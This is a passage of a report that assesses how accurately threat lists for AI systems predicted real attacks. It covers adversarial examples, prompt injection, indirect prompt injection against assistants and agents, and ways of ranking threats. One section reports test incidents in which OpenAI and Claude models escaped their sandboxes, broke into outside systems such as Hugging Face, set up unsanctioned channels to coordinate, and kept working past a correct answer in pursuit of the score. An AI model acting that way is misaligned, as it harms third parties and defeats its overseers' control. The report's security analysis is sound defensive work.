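The group first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, phishers had used decades-old tricks.

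This is good evidence that old tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody computes gradients, because the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A highly successful adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious than their title. They end their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

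They also explained why the attacks in papers are hard to carry out on real systems. Facebook's spam detection, for example, works in layers. The first layers block anyone who makes a great many attempts, which an attacker must do to probe a model. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The verdict draws on several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer learns little from it and has to get past every layer.

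Researchers mostly measured an attacker's effort by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so ranking them by time might well have reversed their order. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

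Later work reached similar conclusions. Papers had reported that attackers with no inside knowledge could fool image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it took this claim from Apruzzese and colleagues and added no new evidence.

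### What practitioners thought

Companies were not preparing for these attacks either. In 2020 Microsoft researchers published interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reports that only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models, which resist adversarial examples. These figures don't show that the threat was small. Raff and colleagues cite other studies in which most practitioners had never come across the subject, and people who don't know about an attack are unlikely to notice one.

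*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) is more informative because it compares the six most studied attacks with how 271 practitioners said they used AI. Each attack could apply to at least one practitioner's system, but researchers often assumed that attackers had access to information, such as the training data, that outsiders seldom have in practice.

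The other 22 organisations may have been right not to assign staff, even if for the wrong reasons. Robust models cost far more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues worked out when the extra mistakes are worth it. Suppose that a normal model has accuracy A and always falls for an attack, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that a robust model treats attacks like any other input but is less accurate by z. If all errors cost the same and we ignore the cost of training, the two models break even when

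z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, so it can lose less than one percentage point. This assumes that falling for an attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much, the robust model's accuracy can drop to about 86%. Raff and colleagues therefore make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models many others build on.

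### Fifteen case studies, four real events

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue was the first serious attempt to collect attacks on machine learning in one place. It held 15 case studies when Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, examined it. Eleven were exercises or research. In one, Microsoft's own testers used valid accounts to get into the company's network, found a model and its training data there, and prepared inputs that disrupted a service on its Azure cloud. The other four were real events:

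- Twitter users corrupted Tay in 2016.
- Somebody flooded VirusTotal, the malware-checking service, with altered copies of a ransomware program. Some detectors then labelled files as that ransomware even though the files could not run.
- Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, left its code and data open to anyone through a badly configured server. A security researcher found the mistake, and nobody is known to have exploited it.
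- Criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a tax office's face check, then issued false invoices. They took $77 million.

Two of the four attacks were poisoning, which gives some support to Marshall and colleagues for ranking it first, though they already knew about one of the two, the attack on Microsoft's chatbot. None of the four required the attacker to compute a gradient. Evasion by spammers and malware writers was far more common than these attacks, but it was so routine that few people wrote it up as an incident.

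Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and asked whether an attacker in each case would have had an easier alternative or any motive to attack. Three were academic experiments. In one of them, researchers copied a translation service for a single pair of languages. The service offered over 100 languages, so an attacker who wanted all of it would have had to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times and could as easily have built a competing service. In three more cases, somebody found a weakness and reported it. The other two were the Chinese tax fraud and a 2011 complaint by Google that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results.

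Tidjon and Khomh thought ATLAS was missing some threats. They searched the AI Incident Database for reports from 2018 to 2022 containing the word "attack" and found 60 after removing duplicates. Only 13 involved techniques of the kind ATLAS describes, and merging similar reports left eight cases that ATLAS lacked. One was a $35 million bank fraud that used a cloned voice. In another, poachers got past a South African park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos.

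The eight are weak evidence that ATLAS had overlooked whole classes of attack. Two of them describe the same experiment, in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used stickers on the road to steer a Tesla into the wrong lane. Another is the 2016 theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That theft exploited a programming error and had nothing to do with machine learning. In several others, people used AI, or just fake accounts, against somebody else. The study does show how much a count of incidents depends on the search term and on what the person counting considers an attack on AI.

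### Why some attacks stayed in the laboratory

When a predicted attack fails to appear, it may be unprofitable, attackers may have an easier route, or it may be happening without anyone reporting it. Defenders can leave an unprofitable attack until somebody finds a way to earn from it. If attackers have an easier route, the predicted attack will become attractive once defenders close that route, as Raff and colleagues expect to happen eventually. If the attack is happening unreported, the defender may already be a victim.

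| Predicted attack | No profit | Easier route | No reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Glasses or hats that fool face recognition | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Voice commands hidden in other sounds | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| Noise added to medical images | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Gradient-based evasion of phishing and malware filters | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
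| Membership inference | Likely | Possible | Likely |

Attacks on **road signs** have had the most publicity. In 2020 researchers at McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and an older Tesla read it as 85 and began to accelerate. The class is therefore *demonstrated*, but no malicious case seems to be on record. Few people could profit from a stranger's crash. Investigators would also probably find the altered sign, so many such attacks are unlikely to have gone unreported. The best evidence that there are easier methods comes from San Francisco, where activists opposed to driverless taxis put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets in 2023 to stop them.

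**Face recognition** is different because attackers clearly gain from fooling it. Researchers had printed glasses and hat stickers that confused it. Gilmer and colleagues thought an attacker at a guarded entrance would prefer a good mask, because it would also have to fool the guard, and Raff and colleagues add that a strange pattern on a hat draws attention. The Chinese criminals fed the system a video of somebody else's face, which they could do without appearing in person or getting past a guard.

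Hidden voice commands were meant to let an attacker control a home assistant with sounds that its owner would not recognise as speech. Gilmer and colleagues noted that disguising the command helps only if the owner is in the room and the assistant does not answer aloud. To activate people's Google devices in 2017, Burger King had an actor in a television advertisement speak the command in plain English.

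For **medical images**, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks happened. Shostack pointed out that anyone who wants to add noise to an X-ray first needs write access to the hospital's image store, and with that access they could do plenty of damage without knowing anything about AI. Criminals who break into hospitals usually demand a ransom. But if someone did alter a few scans, perhaps to support an insurance claim, the hospital might mistake the result for an ordinary misdiagnosis. Membership inference is even harder to notice, because the attacker's queries look like anyone else's.

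Attackers may have had an easier route in all six cases, and probably did in five. This explanation would also have been the easiest to predict in 2018, by asking how else an attacker might get the same result for each entry.

### Attacks the lists lacked

Asking the same question would have revealed some omissions. Siva Kumar and colleagues defined model stealing as reconstructing a model through carefully chosen queries, but in two cases people got the complete model by copying files. In October 2022 intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, and its models were soon circulating online. In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA language model, which the company had been sharing with approved researchers.

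Microsoft's entry on "reprogramming" was right about attackers' motive but wrong about their method. It describes an attacker who makes a model do a task its owner didn't intend, and suggests that spammers might trick an online photo service into solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Criminals did come to want free use of other people's models, but by 2024 they were getting it by stealing passwords and access keys for cloud accounts. They ran language models at the account owners' expense and sometimes resold the access.

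It would be unfair to blame Microsoft for all of this, because Marshall and colleagues wrote their guidance as a supplement to the company's existing security rules and warned that neglecting ordinary security would make attacks on AI trivial. Following both sets of rules would have protected the files and the keys, but a reader who used only the list of AI threats would have prepared for the difficult version of each attack and been open to the simple one.

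Prompt injection, which became the best-known attack on language models, is missing from all three lists for another reason. Few products in 2020 took instructions in ordinary language, so the groups' models of a system had no component that did. Siva Kumar and colleagues called their list a "living document" and promised to add new failures as researchers found them. The Berryville group adapted its 78 risks to language models in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), sixteen months after prompt injection was named.

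## 2022–2026: prompt injection and attacks on AI agents

Products that take instructions in ordinary language began to spread after June 2020, when OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside programmers. The programmers wrote an instruction, such as a request to translate a text into French, and their product pasted the customer's text after it. GPT-3 received the two as one continuous text. From then on, anyone who diagrammed such a product could have asked what would happen if the customer's text also contained an instruction.

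Nobody reported the answer for almost two years, and the first known report was private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company described the attack to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and suggested ways of reducing the risk on 19 May. Preamble kept this confidential until 22 September, and by then others had found the attack independently. Around 11 September, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3 would abandon a translation if the text contained an instruction to do something else. The next day, Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

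People were using the attack within days. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president. AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) records the episode as a hijacking. The users were pranksters, but they made a live product act against its owner's wishes, so the class was *realized* about four and a half months after Preamble's private report.

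### The confused deputy

Prompt injection resembles an accident that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could tell Tymshare's compiler where to save debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, because it kept statistics there. One user gave it the name of a file in that directory that held the billing records, which the user had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote them. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources and had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using.

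An AI assistant that handles somebody's mail is in much the same position. It has the user's permission to open files and send messages, and it reads text written by strangers. *What is the confused deputy problem?*, a glossary entry by the security vendor Identra, connects Hardy's idea with a case Invariant Labs reported in May 2025. In that case, a malicious public message led a coding agent to publish data from private projects.

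Hardy's paper explains why a program with borrowed authority is dangerous, but it doesn't forecast prompt injection. At Tymshare, the user typed a file name where a file name was expected, whereas a prompt has no dependable boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection is a closer precedent for that problem because it exploits the same confusion in databases. Someone who combined the two precedents in 2020 could have derived prompt injection, but nobody seems to have published the combination before the attack appeared, so the analogy is hindsight.

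Prompt injection fits into older classifications only because their categories are broad. In the Berkeley scheme it is an exploratory attack on integrity, and under STRIDE it could be tampering or elevation of privilege. Microsoft's 2019 entry on "reprogramming" came closer, and a generous scorer could count it as a partly correct prediction. But its example was about picture puzzles, and a reader would not have learned from it that plain sentences in an e-mail could be an attack.

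The analogy with SQL injection also misled people about the remedy. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, but a reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took instructions and input separately and was still vulnerable. Others proposed putting the untrusted text in quotation marks or having a second model look for attacks, but both defences soon failed. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it, and by April 2023 he thought separating instructions from input might be impossible with the language models of the time.

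Hardy's own remedy has held up better. He proposed replacing a program's general permissions with *capabilities*, tokens that each identify one file and grant access to it. An agent with fewer permissions can do less harm, even if the model still can't identify the source of its instructions.

### A list derived from ordinary computer security

By early 2023, companies were connecting language models to search engines and mailboxes. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker no longer had to be the person typing, and could instead put instructions in a web page or e-mail and wait for someone else's assistant to read them. They called this *indirect prompt injection*.

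To work out the consequences, they took existing classifications of cyber threats and asked how injected text could cause each threat. They grouped the threats by the harm to the victim, because they expected techniques to change faster than harms. The six categories are information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and attacks on availability. This reasoning was deductive but also relied a good deal on analogy, since the harms were known from older systems and only the route was new.

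Before Microsoft launched its chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, the researchers had built mock applications as a guess at what future products would look like. One was a chat assistant that could search the web, read and send e-mail, look up contacts and keep notes. They later tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and Bing Chat itself, using pages stored on their own computer so that nobody else would come across them. The paper first came out in February, but some of the tests date from a revision in May, after the release of GPT-4.

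Bing Chat asked a user posing as a journalist friendly questions until the user gave a name, then offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. The injected text had told it only to be persuasive without raising suspicion. Bing Chat also announced a fake gift card and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In the mock applications, an e-mail made the assistant send the attack to the user's contacts, and an assistant that had saved the attacker's text in its notes came under the attacker's control again in a later session. The attack on Copilot worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

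Greshake and colleagues found that the attacks were easy to write and that many worked on the first attempt, but did not measure how often they succeeded. All six categories were therefore at least feasible by the time the revised paper appeared. It was not yet known whether they would affect ordinary products or whether criminals would use them.

### What became of the six consequences

| Consequence | Tested in 2023 on | Later research or product flaw | Known use by attackers | Time from prediction to use | Score |
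|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Bing Chat, mock application | EchoLeak, June 2025 | Nx packages, August 2025 | 2.5 years | Partial hit |
| Fraud | Bing Chat | False warnings in Gmail summaries, July 2025 | Attempts, reported March 2026 | About 3 years | Partial hit |
| Malware | Bing Chat (links), mock application (self-spreading text) | Experimental worm, March 2024 | None established | | No hit |
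| Intrusion | Mock applications, Copilot | False memories in ChatGPT, 2024 | Cline, February 2026 | 3 years | Hit |
| Manipulated content | Bing Chat | Already shown on a product | Hidden notes to peer reviewers, July 2025 | 2.4 years | Hit |
| Availability | Bing Chat | OverThink, February 2025 | None established | | No hit |

**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. Aim Labs showed that a single e-mail could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Greshake and colleagues had described this case in a sentence about assistants that can read e-mails, access personal data and send messages, but they couldn't test Microsoft's product because they had no access to it. The public demonstration came 28 months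 after their description. This is their best forecast, because they specified a type of product and an outcome, and could have been wrong.

The first thefts, in August 2025, were simpler. Somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, that prompted AI agents on developers' computers to look for passwords and keys. The attacker's code was already running on those computers, so the agents only helped with the search.

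The clearest intrusion came in February 2026. Cline, the maker of a coding agent, used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports. A researcher, Adnan Khan, published a way to hijack it. Eight days later, somebody released an unauthorised version of Cline's software, apparently after using the same weakness to get the company's credentials. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times. It installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, and seems to have done little else.

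The first well-known users of prompt injection for **manipulated content** were academics. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. The evidence on **fraud** is weaker because it shows only attempts. Palo Alto Networks reported in March 2026 that it had found hidden instructions on live websites, including some meant to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer.

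Attackers have used two of the six predicted classes, a precision of 33%, or 50% if partial hits count as half. That is better than the 14% and 21% for the sample from the 2018–2020 lists, but these classes are much wider. One as wide as "gathering information" was almost certain to be used before long. The narrower forecasts did less well by this measure. No criminal is known to have released text that spreads from one assistant to another, although researchers built such a worm in 2024.

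Companies were slow to act on the warning. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, Schneier quotes researchers who attacked Google's Gemini assistants and said the risk was still "frequently perceived as low".

### Lists of threats to agents

Greshake and colleagues called their applications a first step towards autonomous agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a browser or a mailbox. They expected injected text to spread between agents and thought that agents might reinfect themselves through their own notes. Two years later, such agents were on sale and several groups listed threats to them.

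OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of 15 threats involving AI agents in February 2025. Tech Jack Solutions, which gives this date, explains that the list separates threats new to agents from older ones that agents make worse. *Agent Security* summarises the entries, which include poisoned memory, misuse of tools, false information passed between agents, and human supervisors being given too many requests to approve. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to test them, published a similar list in April 2025, based on failures it had found in those tests.

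OWASP published a shorter list of ten in December. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) gives all ten, including hijacked goals, supply-chain vulnerabilities, poisoned memory and rogue agents. OWASP (2025) illustrated entries with past incidents. It also named two leaders of Microsoft's red team, Peter Bryan and Dan Jones, among the expert reviewers, so agreement between the two organisations' lists is not independent confirmation.

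**Poisoned memory**, in which an attacker plants text that an agent saves and acts on later, appears on all three lists. None of these entries counts as a prediction, because Greshake and colleagues had already shown the attack on a mock assistant in 2023, and Johann Rehberger had shown it on ChatGPT in 2024. Microsoft's red team also tested it on an e-mail assistant, where it worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% of the time once the assistant had instructions to check its memory before replying.

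Real-world use followed OWASP's first list within a year. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "summarise with AI" buttons on websites, so that visitors' assistants would remember the company as a trustworthy source. The companies were looking for customers, and the reports did not show how often the trick worked. The prediction still counts as a hit, and the case also fulfils a forecast by Greshake and colleagues that people would use injected text for undisclosed advertising.

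**Malicious tools** had an entry on Microsoft's list but no separate entry on OWASP's first list. In September 2025, five months after Microsoft's list, Koi Security found that a tool for sending e-mail through AI agents had begun copying every message to the tool's developer. OWASP's December list covers such tools under supply-chain vulnerabilities, but it came out after this attack.

The largest known case involved OpenClaw, a free personal agent that became very popular in January 2026. MITRE, which runs the ATLAS catalogue, published an investigation in February. Its four case studies, which included a poisoned extension and control of the agent through injected text, all came from security researchers. But criminals were already active. Koi Security checked 2,857 extensions in OpenClaw's public library that month and found 341 malicious ones, many of which installed ordinary password-stealing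 software. As with the earlier attacks on AI companies, a defender who expected attackers to reuse old methods would have made good predictions.

### Longer lists and their evidence

Other lists are much longer. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, list 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 variants of those techniques. They plan to update the list when "previously theoretical threats materialize", so it evidently includes some threats that were still theoretical. They also compared their framework with other organisations' on seven criteria, such as whether it covers systems with several agents, and rated only their own as fully meeting all seven.

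Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) used a generative AI model to do much of the work of listing threats in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They gave it thousands of pages describing how such systems work and asked it for possible threats to each part and each connection. They also had it explain how each threat differed from known risks to single AI systems. The model generated about 1,700 threats, which one certified specialist reviewed in a first round. The published list has 193 main entries.

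Their plan sorts the 1,700 threats by maturity. Some are already in use by attackers, some are supported by a theoretical argument or a working demonstration, and others are "emergent" and need watching. This is more informative than a plain list, but the middle group combines *hypothesised* and *feasible* threats, which are very different to a defender. Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the threats before searching the literature on each one, and that search was still under way when they published, so the labels are provisional and it is too early to calculate a hit rate.

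The paper compares its 193 entries with 16 existing frameworks. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, yet the paper also says that no framework covered a majority of any category. This is probably because the percentage is the average score per entry, on a scale from 1 to 3, divided by 3. An average of 1.96 gives 65.3%, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. In any case, coverage measures how far lists agree with each other. As with the answer keys in the STRIDE experiments, nobody checked the entries against later attacks.

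### Models that broke out of their tests

The most serious agent incidents of 2026 had no outside attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in breaking into software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

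OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this came about. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on a server that supplied them with software, though OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate. During the July tests, they set up a new message board, divided up the work and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. The tests included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. Many agents already had an answer that would have scored as correct, but they carried on because they expected stricter marking. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals could have led to a faster response.

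The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In each case the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Another, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

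Anthropic first blamed these incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models had described what they found as part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

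A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the revised view, because its internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

The changed diagnosis affects the scoring. If a bad connection was the whole cause, any ordinary checklist for test environments already covered the problem. If the model's conduct was also to blame, a threat model had to include the model itself as a possible intruder to predict the problem, even though nobody had tampered with it.

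| List | Nearest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | None, since every threat starts with injected text | None |
| OWASP, February 2025 | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | Broad, but covers harmful actions by the agent itself |
| Microsoft red team, April 2025 | Insufficient isolation, where an agent affects systems outside its intended scope | Good on the outcome |
| OWASP, December 2025 | Rogue agents | Partial |
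| Chang and colleagues, December 2025 | Collusion between agents | OpenAI's case only |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | Threats specific to groups of agents | OpenAI's case at most |

The "Rogue agents" entry fits these incidents poorly, despite its name. Tenable (2025) summarises it as compromised agents that are misaligned or act against their original purpose. Nobody had compromised these models, and Anthropic found no evidence that its own had goals beyond the task they had been given. OpenAI's agents fit somewhat better, because some of them dropped their tasks to help what they called the "swarm". Nguyen and colleagues had excluded risks that a single agent could pose, which rules out all four of Anthropic's incidents, because each involved one model working alone.

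Microsoft's entry is the closest match, though reading it would not have led anyone to expect a break-in during a safety test. Together, the lists of security threats should count as a partial hit.

Researchers in AI safety could more fairly claim to have foreseen this. OpenAI traces the behaviour to *reward hacking*, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, and cites a program from about ten years earlier that collected points in a boat race without finishing it. A much closer warning came in September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its model o1 had used a misconfigured part of the test system to get the answer to a security exercise whose target had failed to start. The model stayed inside OpenAI's test environment. Anthropic's earliest known incident came 16 months after that report, and the attack on Hugging Face came 22 months after it.

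Anthropic knew about both tendencies in milder forms and did not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. But its pre-release tests "did not anticipate them", because it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its bounds. It had also assumed that a test environment with nothing sensitive inside carried little risk. Its threat model lacked a premise, as those for protocols and processors had in earlier decades, and Anthropic concluded that "we need to change how we model such threats".

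### Why the lags were shorter

Predictions about language models and agents reached real attackers much sooner than earlier ones had.

| Attack class | Prediction | First known use by attackers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through the tools that build software | 1974 | 2009 | 35 years |
| Tampering with software in distribution | 1972 | 1999 | At most 27 years |
| Poisoning | 2006 | By 2017 | At most 12 years |
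| Intrusion by indirect prompt injection | 2023 | 2026 | 3 years |
| Manipulated content by indirect prompt injection | 2023 | 2025 | 2.4 years |
| Malicious tools for agents | April 2025 | September 2025 | 5 months |

Wide deployment is only part of the explanation. Attackers had few learning systems to poison in 2006, whereas Bing Chat came out in the same month as the first version of the paper by Greshake and colleagues. But hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots well before the first serious attacks of this kind, when hijacking a chatbot seldom gave a criminal anything to sell. The thefts and intrusions began in 2025 and 2026, when coding agents had access to passwords and could run programs.

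Prompt injection is also easy to test, since a researcher or a prankster needs only an account and some sentences. That ease probably explains why demonstrations came so quickly, but it doesn't explain why criminals used the technique. Processor attacks were also easy for specialists to test, yet no criminal is known to have used one. Prompt injection differs in that it takes little skill and can lead to stolen credentials or control of a machine. In Cline's case, publication may have given the attacker the method, which would explain the gap of only eight days.

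The shortest lags are short mainly because of when the lists were written. Microsoft's red team worked from failures it had already seen, and attackers had already used malicious agent tools by the time OWASP published its December list. A lag measured from such a list is little evidence of foresight. Greshake and colleagues are the main exception, because they built their mock assistants before the products existed. Their lags of two to three years are therefore the better guide to how much warning a derived list gave. Even those lags may overstate how long attackers took, since the products Greshake and colleagues had in mind took another year or two to arrive.

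## 2019–2026: ranking threats by the evidence behind them

A warning of two or three years helps defenders only if they can tell which of the hundreds of listed attacks to prepare for. Security teams have long had the same problem with ordinary software flaws. By May 2026 the CVE list, a public register that numbers each known flaw, had more than 318,000 entries, and no organisation can fix them all at once. Several schemes rank the flaws, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to whether anyone has used a flaw in an attack.

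### Severity, past use and probability

The basic Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score does not reflect whether attackers have used a flaw. An analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complicated the attack is, what access it takes, whether a victim has to act first, and how badly it would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula converts these entries into a score from 0 to 10. Cisco Talos' *less panic patching more precision* contrasts a flaw that scores 9.8 and that nobody will ever exploit with one that scores 7.2 and that criminals are already using. A team that fixes flaws in order of score will start with the one nobody will exploit. Version 4 of the system, from 2023, has an optional entry for whether attackers have used the flaw, but if the analyst leaves it blank, the score is calculated as if they have.

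CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes the opposite approach in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, started in November 2021. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and users can do something about it. It then sets a deadline for federal agencies to deal with the flaw. At the end of 2025 the catalogue held just under 1,500 flaws, about half a percent of the CVE list. The catalogue should contain very few false alarms, but a flaw appears there only after somebody has suffered an attack.

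The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which researchers first presented in 2019, tries to warn defenders before the first attack. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, its machine learning model takes in about 1,400 signals every day, from sources that include databases of attack code and activity on the dark web. Each score is a forecast with a probability and a deadline, which lists of attack classes almost never contain. A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 3%, but if attackers exploited 200 out of 1,000 flaws that had each scored 3%, the model would plainly be wrong.

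EPSS has a track record. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test from May 2026 in which version 4 of the model scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random guess about 0.025. If the developers used the same measure for earlier versions, the score for a random guess equals the share of flaws that attackers exploited, or about one in 40. Empirical Security trained version 5 partly with Anthropic's Mythos models in mind, because it expected AI to uncover many new flaws.

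The OWASP Top 10 ranks kinds of weakness in web applications, not individual flaws. According to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, the 2025 edition draws on data from a dozen organisations, covering nearly 3 million applications, and on a survey of 221 security experts. OWASP lets the survey decide up to two of the ten places because a new weakness can take years to show up in the data. Testers first have to understand it and build it into their tools. In 2025 the experts' votes moved software supply chain failures, such as tampered updates, up the list.

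| Scheme | What it ranks | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | One flaw in one product | Properties of the flaw | Score from 0 to 10 |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities | One flaw in one product | Confirmed use by attackers | Listed or not, with a deadline |
| EPSS | One flaw in one product | About 1,400 signals | Probability of use within 30 days |
| OWASP Top 10 | A kind of weakness | Test data and a survey | Rank from 1 to 10 |

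Only the last of the four can rate an attack class that nobody has used, and it does so by a vote. The other three can rate only individual flaws that have a CVE number. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, had a CVE number and a CVSS score of 9.3, although Microsoft said it had affected no customers. Indirect prompt injection, the class EchoLeak belongs to, has no CVE number, and neither does poisoning.

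A vote can respond quickly, but it reflects what is currently popular as well as foresight. OWASP's editors also added a warning, outside the top ten, about trusting AI-written code. Their lead author, Tanya Janca, admitted that they had no data showing that such code causes significantly more risk than code written by people. They relied instead on professional experience, feedback and what people were sharing online. The warning may well be right, but nobody yet knows how often warnings of this kind prove correct.

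### Grades of evidence for attacks on AI

In September 2025 MITRE added a "technique maturity" field to the data file for ATLAS, its catalogue of classes of attack on AI. The field grades the evidence for each technique as *feasible* (shown in research), *demonstrated* (shown on a realistic system) or *realized* (used by a real attacker). At that time the catalogue had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, more than twice as many case studies as in 2022.

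The grades became easier to use the next spring. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a website filter that shows only techniques at a chosen grade, so that defenders can separate emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE also began releasing monthly updates. Its May data file lists 101 techniques under 16 attacker goals (MITRE, 2026).

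The grade shows whether an attack has ever worked and in what setting, which is more than most lists offer, but it is a poor substitute for a probability. A technique that one attacker used once has the same grade as one that criminals use every day. A grade can rise, but there is little reason to lower it, even if the vulnerable product no longer exists. Broadly defined techniques also reach the top grade sooner than narrow ones, for the same reason that broad predictions come true more often.

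ATLAS has no grade for attacks that exist only as an argument. Chang and colleagues object that it relies on documented attacks "rather than forward-looking scenarios". The objection is partly fair, because such a catalogue could not have included Barreno's warning about slowdown attacks until researchers demonstrated one twelve years later. But ATLAS accepts laboratory results, so it can list an attack before criminals use it, and its strict admission rule makes its entries trustworthy. Chang and colleagues were also promoting a rival framework from Cisco. Their comparison gives ATLAS a "No" for coverage of tools and multi-agent systems, although three months earlier ATLAS had added more than a dozen techniques for attacking agents, including the misuse of an agent's tools.

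Nobody seems to have built an equivalent of EPSS for attacks on AI, and the data would hardly support one. If attackers exploit one published software flaw in 40, EPSS has thousands of exploited flaws to learn from. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the public pages of AVID, a database of flaws in AI. The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it covers every kind of harm, including a fatal accident with a self-driving car. The fields that would help separate attacks from accidents, such as the attacker's intent, are optional, and contributors often leave them empty.

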